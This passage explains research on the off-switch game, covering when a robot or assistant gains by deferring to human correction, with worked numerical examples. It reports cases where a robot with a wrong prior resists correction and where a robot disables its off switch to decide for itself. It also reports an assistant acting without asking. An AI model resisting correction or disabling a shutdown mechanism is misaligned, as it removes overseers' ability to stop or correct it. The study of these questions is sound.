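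Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a more forgiving kind of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction}).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and its slope $\pi'$ measures how strongly their choice depends on the action's value. A correction is any choice that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the robot's expected gain because the person's corrections depend on the action's value, and the second is the loss it would expect if corrections came at random.

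Deferring to a person isn't always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident robot making the same calculation would also ignore a competent adult.

A robot that is as uncertain as possible about what people want can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are only partly rational, a robot must have some uncertainty to keep deferring to them. It warns against building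 AI systems on models that don't represent uncertainty, which include most reward models.

Wrong starting beliefs are a more serious threat, because the robot can't detect them through its own calculations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an objection by Carey that a robot with a wrong prior about the person's values or rationality may resist correction even under the framework meant to prevent such resistance. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.78, but a bad prior leads the robot to 0.99. It also correctly believes that its owner errs 5% of the time. It values acting at 9.7 points and waiting at 9.4, so it acts. At 0.78, acting is worth 3.4 points and waiting 7.2. Watching the owner more closely may not fix the prior, since the robot can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes using behaviour alone.

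In the original game, the switch is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

### Private information

The person may know something the robot doesn't, which strengthens the case for waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot with a perfect copy of someone's reward function could choose a disastrous action because it lacked a fact the person had.

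If the robot also has private information, deferring can be the wrong choice even when the person is rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files that works properly on only one of two operating system versions. The user knows which version the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits, with every combination equally likely. The assistant can run the code, propose it or drop it.

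Suppose compatible code is worth 10 points, old code on the new system −4, and new code on the old system −20. If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. Running it would average −5 points on the old system, so the user refuses there, and 3 on the new one, so the user agrees. Always asking therefore averages 1.5 points. The assistant could instead run old code without asking, which averages 3 points, and ask only about new code. The user would then know that any request meant new code and would allow it only on the new system, for an average of 5. This policy averages 4 points overall, so in the best joint strategy the assistant acts without asking half the time.

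If the assistant could say which code it had, the user could always choose correctly, and asking every time would be worth 5. Similarly, the coffee robot's owner knows how they feel about the laptop, but the robot may have better evidence about its own grip. If the robot asks only "Shall I take the long route?", the owner may agree to a delivery with an even chance of a spill. With an accurate estimate of that chance as well, the owner could tell the robot to stop.
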